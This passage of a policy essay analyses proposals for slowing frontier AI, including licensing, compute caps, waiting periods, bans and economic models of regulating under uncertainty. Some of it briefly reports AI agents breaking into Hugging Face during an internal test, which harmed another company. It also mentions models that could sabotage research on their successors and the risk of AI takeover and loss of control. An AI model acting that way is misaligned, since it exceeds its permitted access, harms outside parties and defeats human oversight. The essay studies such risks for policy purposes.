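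Anthropic's thresholds would spare most start-ups. The burden would fall on companies once they grew large enough to threaten the leaders, and Khan compares similar requirements in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth at that point. Public funding for evaluations would reduce the burden. Raising the threshold would too, but it would also exempt small developers of dangerous models.

A licensing agency may also come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call *regulatory capture*. An AI agency would be especially vulnerable because developers have the models, the best testing methods and most of the experts. Amodei's own example, the Federal Aviation Administration, illustrates the risk. It let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

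The FRONTIER Act tries to limit capture by licensing private verifiers, who would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. They would check the largest developers at least every six months and report any imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Their standard is close to the break-even test, since a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. But each developer would hire its own verifier, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's framework suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign them to developers at random.

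Licensing the verifiers also shifts the problem of the missing test to the official who grants the licences. That official would have to find that a verifier's methods are adequate to ensure acceptable risk. If the official took that standard literally, nobody might qualify, and developers have no duty to hire a verifier until someone does. A looser reading could allow a licensed verifier to approve models with unproven methods.

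Khan thinks public consultation and written reasons for each rule change would help prevent capture. They would also slow the agency down. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law, which could reflect the companies' influence or ordinary compromise.

### Delay, politics and developers abroad

A deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but the default then applies to every model the agency hasn't examined in time. Suppose the agency has a perfect test but time to examine only 20 of the 40 large models. If the rest go ahead, the agency stops four dangerous models on average, for a gain of 80. If the rest have to wait, all eight dangerous models stay off the market, and even if the 16 untested harmless ones lose their whole value, the gain is 144. Each additional model examined is worth 4 if untested models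 go ahead and 0.8 if they wait, so an agency that must approve by default needs staff more urgently.

Officials might also refuse a licence for political reasons, for example to punish a company that had criticised the government. The FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to the commerce secretary, a political appointee, who could overrule the department's head of AI security. The secretary would have to notify Congress of each order within three days. Ordinary court review would begin only after a final order, so a company might never get to challenge a provisional order that lapsed.

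Anthropic proposes stronger protections, including equal treatment of equally capable models and a requirement that the agency go to court for any remedy. These would make it harder to refuse a release for political reasons, but also harder to stop a model on the available evidence, which is incomplete.

A president who doubts the danger may never use a power to block a release. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax in a September 2026 post. A law that required officials to act on certain findings would depend less on who was in office, though someone would still have to make the findings.

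The same post argued that China would do nothing to hold AI back. An American licence could cover foreign models sold in the United States, but not what people do with them elsewhere. Open-weight models catch up with the hacking abilities of closed ones so quickly that a six-month licensing process could end at about the time similar abilities became free to download. The delay might widen the gap between closed and open-weight models, though, if foreign developers partly rely on copying models that American companies have released.

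The more harmless models the regulator refuses, the more foreign development weakens the case for licensing. If the possible harm is very large, refusing all 40 large models is worthwhile only if refusing a harmless model leads to a dangerous release elsewhere less than a quarter of the time. Refusing only the 16 flagged models stops 6.4 dangerous models and 9.6 harmless ones on average, so it is worthwhile as long as this happens less than two-thirds of the time. Even a weak test with known error rates would therefore make a licence much less vulnerable to competition from abroad.

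## Pauses, waiting periods and limits on research compute

A licensing agency has to judge models one at a time. A government that can't tell which models are dangerous could instead slow the development of all of them, to give researchers more time to build tests and safeguards before more capable models arrive. In a *pause*, developers stop making frontier models more capable. *Pacing* is a broader term for any deliberate delay in AI reaching a given level of capability.

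In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the best-known call for a pause as an open letter. The signers asked all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers wouldn't agree to one. No major developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

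Later that year, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed that when a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and other developers would pause related work. They would resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. This is less blunt than stopping everyone for six months, but it requires tests good enough for deciding when to pause and when to resume.

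The idea returned in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees. Without calling for a slowdown, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for one, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

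OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. According to figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. One signer from Google DeepMind said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

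The signers agreed on much less than the word "slowdown" suggests. Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds who now works at OpenAI, also signed. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him as saying that he and most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the statement too mild, because he doesn't expect security measures to hold once AI starts improving itself in earnest.

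### The AI Futures Project's four options

A week after the statement, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which proposes four ways for the US government to slow the country's AI companies. The proposals are meant mainly to reduce *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues spent about a week on them and call them tentative.

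The simplest option is a temporary halt to all improvements in frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for customers, leaving none for training or experiments.

A less severe rule would set minimum shares of compute. Companies might have to spend at least 70% on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else, including secret work on more capable models. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really safety research. They would check that the company published all the code and results from that 25%, with limited exceptions. A company could still do capability research there, but its competitors could read it. (Whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research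 is a separate question, which Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, has modelled.)

Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could still use the newest models. METR estimates that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, so a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a sixth as long as a new one can. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage the research that produces its successor.

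The last option is a *risk ceiling*, a legal cap on the risk of catastrophe that a company may create in a given period. Lifland and colleagues give the example of 1% existential risk a month per company, as estimated by independent assessors. A company could then choose the cheapest way to stay below the ceiling. It might switch to a safer kind of model that needs ten times as much compute, or keep improving its models if it had strong evidence that they were safe.

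A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling of 1% a month would cause an 11% risk over a year and 45% over five years. If four companies did so and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be 38% in the first year. The larger problem is that an assessor today could hardly tell 1% a month from 0.1%, judging by METR's review of Anthropic.

Lifland and colleagues call the first three options "imperfect proxies" for the risk they want to reduce. They consider a well-run risk ceiling ideal, but would start with the simplest measure and work towards a ceiling, using either the minimum shares or the older-models rule, but not both. A halt needs little preparation, and it is easier to check that a company does no training than that it does the right amount. They see a halt as a stopgap until the government can enforce rules that let training resume, and would skip it if catastrophic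 capabilities still seemed far enough away. They also worry that, because risk assessment is subjective, a malicious or incompetent government could more easily misuse a ceiling.

This sequence makes sense if delay is the main danger, but it means the government would use its most disruptive tool when it knew least about whether that tool was needed.

### Auditing how companies use their chips

All these rules require someone to check what a company's chips are doing. Otherwise, a company could comply in the data centres that auditors visit and do the forbidden work elsewhere. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) therefore proposes that companies first report regularly how they use their compute, and that outside auditors verify the reports.

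Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, combine this disclosure with a cap on capability research. In Dean and Larsen's full version of the plan, the process has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip time, the person or account responsible and, depending on the job, the code, data or model involved.
2. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work and other work. A job that improves both capability and safety counts as capability work.
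3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as other work.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The two researchers illustrate the plan with an invented company before and after it moves compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
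| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability work, starting in January 2027, would delay an *intelligence explosion* by about a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their successors so fast that progress far outpaces anything humans could achieve. They think a year probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

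A rough calculation also gives a delay of about a year. The invented company spends 66% of its compute on capability work, including training on customer data, so a 15% cap leaves it with less than a quarter of that. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, as the compute for the largest training runs did in Heim and Koessler's figures, its capability research will return to its old level in about 13 months. A cap on the share therefore delays growth in research but doesn't stop it, and a government that wanted research to stay level would have to keep lowering the cap.

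A company could get around the cap by labelling capability research as something else or running it on another company's chips. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a much stronger reason to cheat than a reporting duty does. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. The slowdown would be weaker than planned but still large, because the starting point is 66%.

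A rule about older models also has loopholes. Lifland points out that an auditor would have to check that no internal job was running a restricted model, and that the company wasn't using its own new public model or a competitor's model to do the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean judge caps about as good as such a rule or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap slows research immediately, while the rule has more effect later, when AI does more of the work.

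### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei called for slower AI development because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because he thought a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could do catastrophic damage. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed giving evaluators employee-like access to each company, coordinating among companies in democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The companies need government help to coordinate because some agreements among competitors would raise legal problems.

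In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would include a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

It is difficult to decide which uses of AI in AI development to restrict. AI companies have used models for years to write routine code, and nobody wants to forbid that. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and that successor might build the next. To separate the two, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency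 could lengthen the period substantially. This is the same kind of rule as the AI Futures Project's nine-month delay, but shorter.

Anthropic itself has promised an even shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the company may lengthen the wait over time. As worded, neither the promise nor the proposed law would stop a company from selling the new model or using it for safety research.

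The mathematician Olle Häggström finds 14 days almost absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from being unable to stop its AI. Even if the company made no progress during each wait, the promise would delay that point by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. The table applies the same calculation to the longer waits.

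| Wait | Extra time over six generations | Most generations a year if each model builds the next | Growth in time horizon during the wait, at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 26 | 1.1-fold |
| 60 days | About 1 year | 6 | 1.5-fold |
| 90 days | About 1.5 years | 4 | 1.8-fold |
| 9 months | 4.5 years | 1.3 | 5.7-fold |

The wait adds at most 14 days to each generation, because people and older models would keep working during it. That has little effect at today's pace. If a new generation takes six months, the wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%. It would matter more if models began to build their successors in days, because it would then take up most of the cycle. But it would still allow up to 26 generations a year, far too many for people to study each one properly, so a waiting period would have to be much longer than Anthropic's to work as a speed limit.

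Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step and an experiment. According to Häggström, Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström rejects this excuse because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic has also made a larger delay, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in forced his company to pause its own training. Companies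 will evidently accept some delay on their own, but each company decides how long its delay lasts, and other companies don't have to follow.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace, and notes that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company, Anthropic, is winning. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic decide how long the wait lasts, but a weaker argument against a law that an independent agency applies to every company.

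### Bans, moratoria and a treaty

Some legislators want to stop frontier AI development, at least for a time. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

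The list of traits largely determines how blunt the ban would be. A ban on superintelligence alone wouldn't affect any current product, but it might come too late, because officials would have to recognise a superintelligent model before it was dangerous. Adding precursors would let the government act earlier but would also stop more harmless models. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Legislators would then need to distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary AI-written code, as Amodei's waiting period is meant to do, or they could end up banning both.

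Sanders had already tried to act much further up the supply chain. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. The moratorium would affect hospitals and weather forecasters as well as frontier developers, and would not restrict chips already in use.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have proposed an international halt in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, keep current AI applications available, and verify that members complied. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) explains in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to declare runs above 10^22 FLOP and get approval for them. The smaller of the two Meta models from 2024, which has been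 public for two years, used about six times the upper limit, so the ban would stop anyone from training a new model with that much compute.

### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht sorts pacing proposals by what they control. Input limits reduce the resources for AI development, safety gates make developers meet a safety standard before they go further, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. He thinks lasting pacing will need all three in sequence. The proposals above fit his categories roughly as follows.

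| Category | Proposals | What the regulator must be able to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Input limit | Halt on capability gains, minimum compute shares, 15% cap, data-centre moratorium, MIRI's training limits | Where the chips are and what they are doing |
| Safety gate | Coordinated pausing, risk ceiling | Whether a model or company is safe enough |
| Speed limit | Waiting periods, compute shares that the government adjusts when capabilities rise too fast | How fast capabilities are rising, or when each model finished training and who uses it |

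Safety gates target the harm most directly, but they depend on the missing safety test. Regulators without that test can use only waiting periods and input limits, which slow safe and dangerous work alike. A waiting period could also count as an input limit, since it keeps researchers from using the best research tool.

Leicht expects governments to want pacing soon, perhaps after more incidents or when politicians hear about recursive self-improvement. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Leicht predicts that if nobody has prepared a clever mechanism by the time governments want pacing, politicians will choose a blunt one. They might close a laboratory or two, ban new models, or order companies to use all their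 compute for customers.

That last example is how the AI Futures Project would enforce its halt. Both sides consider it crude, but Lifland and colleagues would use it to gain time for something better, while Leicht fears that an unprepared government would end up with it. They disagree mostly about politics. In *Press Play To Continue*, written in March, Leicht argued that a broad anti-AI coalition would pass the easy domestic part of a pause, claim victory and put off the hard part. If he is right, a stopgap could last for years unless the law specifies when it ends.

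He also suggests that people who want fast AI progress have reason to support moderate pacing, because a government that feels it has lost control may take over the industry.

### What safety researchers would do with the time

A slowdown reduces risk only if somebody uses the extra time well. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would hurt safety research by denying researchers stronger models to work on. Researchers learn by trying methods on real systems and seeing what fails. She thought alignment research had made poor progress before large language models, when it was mostly theoretical.

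Amodei similarly argues that studying the models of 2023 for alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because they couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He thinks today's models, by contrast, offer an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

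Belrose's objection is strongest against a long halt, because researchers would eventually run out of things to learn from the existing models. It hardly applies to a waiting period, because safety researchers can use the new model from the first day. Under minimum compute shares, they would have older models but far more compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, all research outside capability work gets 4% of the company's compute before pacing, so a 25% minimum for safety would be at least a sixfold increase. The company might struggle to find enough good researchers to use that much compute.

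### Progress that builds up during a pause

If a government stops training runs but companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms, the first model after the pause could be a large jump. Suppose the compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and better algorithms have the effect of doubling compute every nine months. After a one-year pause, a developer could train a model with about ten times the effective compute of the last one. Researchers would have had an extra year to prepare, but not the intermediate models, from which they might have learned what was going wrong while the damage was still small.

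Lifland worries especially about the algorithms, because thieves could steal the unused improvements during the pause, or the improvements could spread to other developers without theft. He therefore prefers to slow research itself, not only delay training runs. A cap on research compute slows research because developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

The cap doesn't get rid of the chips, though. A company that moved from 15% back to 66% overnight would have more than four times as much compute for capability work, plus any it had added while the cap was in force. Raising the cap in steps would avoid most of this jump. Steps are easy to write into a law that sets an adjustable limit, such as a percentage, and much harder to write into one that either bans the work or allows it.

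A moratorium on data centres would limit the stock of chips as well, at least within the country. Leicht expects the investment, computing power and skilled people to move elsewhere, and progress to resume outside democratic control.

### Rivals abroad

Leicht argues that even someone who cares only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause, mainly because a pause in one country might make matters worse and a worldwide one needs a treaty that a single well-placed country could undermine by becoming a haven for AI development. This part of his argument, headed "Second Best Is Worst", has the same form as Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem, since a domestic pause that would be right if other countries joined may be wrong if they don't.

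Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to train on and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect would be. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the 15% cap delayed American developers by a year and Chinese developers by six months, the lead would shrink by six months, which is half of a 12-month lead and all of a 6-month one. The same American delay would eliminate even a 12-month lead if Chinese developers kept their old pace.

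The smaller proposals would shorten the lead much less. A single 90-day wait would shorten it by at most three months, though waits for every model generation would add up. A six-week delay is minor unless a company keeps repeating it.

How bad it would be to lose the lead depends on which danger is the main concern. If the concern is that an authoritarian government will use powerful AI against other countries, every month of the lead has value. If the concern is that developers will lose control of their models, it matters less who builds the first uncontrollable one, and a lead helps only if the leading companies use some of it to slow down.

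## What formal models say about slowing down under uncertainty

Most proposals for slowing AI set a limit, such as 15% of compute or a 90-day wait. A government could instead tax capability research and let each company decide how much to cut. If the government knew what holding back would cost the companies, either tool could get the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out which tool does better when the government doesn't know those costs.

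### A tax or a limit

A unit of restraint is a unit of capability research that a developer gives up. Under a tax, the developer cuts back until one more unit of restraint would cost it more than the tax it saves. The tax therefore fixes the cost of the last unit, but the amount of restraint depends on costs the regulator can't see. A limit fixes the amount of restraint and lets the cost of the last unit vary.

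Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the tax over the limit is

Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / 2C″²

C″ is how quickly the cost of each extra unit of restraint rises. B″ is how quickly the benefit of each extra unit changes, and it is negative because the first units do the most good. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. If the benefit of an extra unit falls faster than its cost rises, Δ is negative and the limit is better.

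Suppose that, at q units of restraint, one more unit costs either q + 1 or q − 1, with equal probability, and brings a benefit of 20 − 3q. The expected cost of one more unit equals its benefit at q = 5, so the regulator can choose between a tax of 5 per unit and a requirement of 5 units. Under the tax, the developer chooses 4 units of restraint if the cost is high and 6 if it is low. The ideal amounts are 4.75 and 5.25, so the requirement comes closer. Its average loss is 0.125, compared with 1.125 for the tax, so the tax's advantage over the requirement, Δ, is −1. If the benefit of one more unit fell more slowly, as 7.5 − 0.5q, the ideal amounts would be 4.33 and 5.67, and the tax would be better by 0.25 on average.

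A steep benefit curve means harm rises sharply when restraint falls short. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. If the government offers a price per flight, it may get too few, which is a disaster, or too many, which is only wasteful. AI is similar if the danger jumps at some level of capability. For harms like fraud, where each additional unit of AI use probably does about as much damage as the last, a tax looks better.

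Uncertainty about the size of the harm doesn't appear in the formula, because it makes both tools worse by the same amount. So not knowing how dangerous AI is isn't enough reason to choose a limit over the other tool. This uncertainty does favor a limit if restraint tends to be most valuable when it is most expensive, which seems likely if both depend on how capable the next models turn out to be. In the second example, if the benefit of a unit were 0.5 higher whenever its cost was 1 higher than expected, and 0.5 lower whenever its cost was 1 lower, the limit would be better by 0.25.

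The tax works better when there are many developers with unrelated costs, because those with lower costs hold back more and the errors partly cancel out. In the first example, the tax would be the better tool with more than three such developers. But frontier companies buy similar chips and use similar methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together. A government can also combine the tools, for example by adding a minimum and a maximum amount of restraint to a tax. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that the best combination works better than either tool alone.

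The argument for limits assumes that the regulator can limit what causes the harm. A compute cap limits only compute, so it loses much of its advantage as algorithms improve.

### Learning about harms by waiting or by using AI

In Weitzman's model, the regulator sets its rule once, but people who want to slow AI down usually expect to learn something during the delay. The case for waiting depends on how they would learn it.

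Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a new technology that every sector of the economy could adopt but that might prove disastrous. They assume that evidence about the risk arrives over time, even if few sectors use the technology. If the disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Sectors should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least harm, and adoption should usually speed up only once society is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

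A technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. Suppose a sector produces 1 unit a year with the old technology and 1.2 with the new one, but using the new one after a disaster would do 2.4 units of damage a year. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and society discounts the future at 5% a year. If a disaster is coming, it has a 5% chance of arriving each year and a 50% chance of leaving the sector unable to switch back. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, the sector should adopt it once the probability that a disaster is coming falls below 8.6%. If it improves by 4%, the sector should wait until that probability is below 5.2%. Faster improvement makes permanent damage grow faster, and it also means that a short delay gives up less relative to the gains still to come.

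Companies that don't pay for all the damage a technology causes adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If the government can't set those taxes, it can still improve matters with a blunt restriction that bans the technology in the sectors with the most potential for harm and is lifted once the risk is low enough.

These results depend on people learning about harms without using the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) assumes instead that people learn about harms by using it. His model has two periods, and the more widely people adopt AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover a harm before the second. Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives the example of whether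 AI will replace workers, which is hard to assess until companies use it.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI causes damage of 4, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. The table shows the best policy for different probabilities that AI is harmful.

| What society can do | Full adoption | Partial adoption | No adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn nothing | Below 25% | – | Above 25% |
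| Learn, and undo adoption | Below 39% | – | Above 39% |
| Learn, but not undo adoption | Below 15% | 15% to about 29% | Above about 29% |

In Gans's model, if society can undo adoption, it is worth accepting an expected loss now to find out whether AI is harmful. If it can't, a cautious start is often better. For example, if the probability that AI is harmful is 25%, society should adopt it half as widely as it could and expand if no harm appears. These figures come from solving Gans's equations directly, because the formulas in his 2024 manuscript contain algebra errors.

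Gans's argument is strong for harms that are visible, common and reversible, but much weaker for sudden catastrophes. Developers can also learn from a real model before people adopt it. OpenAI, for example, learned a good deal about its agents from an internal test, although that test harmed another company.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can learn about its technology either by scaling it up or by waiting at the current scale. The company can never scale back down, so scaling up risks locking in a dangerous technology, while waiting delays the benefits of a good one. The company may know more than the regulator. It may also care less about harm to others, or gain more than society does if the technology turns out well.

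The paper's preferred policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period. The regulator works out how far it would scale up if the decision were its own, given what it knows at the time, and sets the cap there. It recalculates the cap when new evidence arrives.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other rule has a better worst case than a cap, whatever the company knows and however reckless it is. In the worst case, the company knows nothing more than the regulator and always goes as far as the cap allows, so the regulator gets the result it would have chosen itself. A company that is more eager than society will go slower than that only when it has a reason, such as private evidence of danger, that would make society want it to slow down too. Its private information can therefore only help.

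A tax works less reliably than a cap because the right tax depends on what the developer stands to gain or lose. Suppose society gains 10 if a model is good and loses 10 if it is bad, while the developer gains 10 or loses 2. Society benefits on average only if the model is more likely to be good than bad, and a tax of 4 per release would lead the developer to release only in those cases. But if the developer would gain 30 from a good model, it would pay the tax and release any model with more than a 19% chance of being good. It would therefore release a model with a 40% chance, even though society would expect to lose 2. A cap of zero would prevent that release however much the developer hoped to earn.

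The cap isn't always better than a tax. If the regulator puts the chance of a good model at 60%, it allows the release. A developer who privately knows that the chance is only 30% would still go ahead if it stood to gain 10 from a good model and lose 2 from a bad one, and a tax of 4 would have stopped it. The cap is best for a regulator that wants protection against the worst case, but one with good information about a company's profits might do better on average with a tax.

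The speed limit also requires no commitment from the regulator. Under other rules, the regulator might want to change the rule after seeing what the company did, and a company that expected this could slow down or speed up to influence the next rule. The regulator has no reason to abandon the speed limit, because the limit is always what it would choose on its current evidence. If the technology can reach only a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule that provides the best guarantee without requiring commitment. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the same kind of limit remains best if waiting also gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

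A 15% cap written into law would be an adaptive speed limit only if an agency could raise or lower it. The result also assumes that the regulator can observe and cap the scale of the technology itself, that there are no foreign rivals, and that a company's interests move with society's, apart from a bias towards speed. The last assumption may not hold for a company that profits from harm, which may slow down for reasons that don't benefit society. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

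### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) asks whether a slowdown can achieve enough in the time available. In his model, a government promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the leading company.

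Gan's scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% probability of an irreversible loss of human control. The danger has two sources. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it adds up every month. *Step hazard* comes from moving to a more capable model, and its total depends on how far capability rises and not on how long that takes. Safety research reduces both:

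monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard. Developing the same models more slowly adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged, so a slowdown has to produce enough safety knowledge to offset the longer exposure.

Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, a rate at which the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 11 days. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or roughly 1.6% for each of three companies. The hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Even if a company puts all its compute into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. The company has 30 months, the normal 18 plus 12 months of permitted delay.

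Seventeen months is 57% of 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

The company also has to develop AI during those 30 months, so safety research has to be somewhat more productive than that for a plan to work. In Gan's plan, the company spends the first 12 months only on safety and then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so the capability research that would have taken half its compute takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. The company can keep both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%.

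Customers get nothing for 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value of five years of AI services because the services become much more valuable later in the period. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, customers would lose 4.1% under a plan with 7.5 months of pure safety research, which would also leave a risk of 8%.

The ceiling alone guarantees little. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77%. Gan also simulates a company that slows down just enough to stay below the ceiling and moves the freed compute to safety. At the assumed productivity, the risk falls only from 75% to 64.5%. Most of the benefit of the 12-month plan comes from doing a lot of safety research before the dangerous models exist.

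With the usual share of compute going to safety, a short pause that begins late, after about month 16, adds more risk than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little development left to make safer. The best time to pause moves later if stronger models make safety research more productive and lessons from early models lose their value. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best start for a 12-month pause is about month 9.

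### What varies when safety research disappoints

Gan's ceiling limits the hazard each month, so the delay gets longer if safety research goes badly. Most of the AI Futures Project's other options fix how companies use their compute. Development then follows the same schedule however well safety research goes, and the risk varies instead. As in Weitzman's trade-off, each rule controls one outcome and leaves the other uncertain.

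The next table compares four rules that each delay AI by about a year at the assumed productivity. It shows how much each rule changes the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, relative to the 75% probability at full speed.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for safety and customers | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
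| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.5 | −4.7 if it begins at once |
| Only older models may do AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | −10.5 | +20.1 | Development never finishes |

When safety research is a quarter as productive, the ceiling delays AI by 52 months instead of 12. The monthly hazard is lower, but it lasts so long that the total risk is higher than at full speed. This result depends on holding the full-speed risk at 75% even when safety research is less productive. If the models instead stay equally dangerous, halving the productivity of safety research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%. The ceiling then lowers it to 88.1%, but takes almost 33 months.

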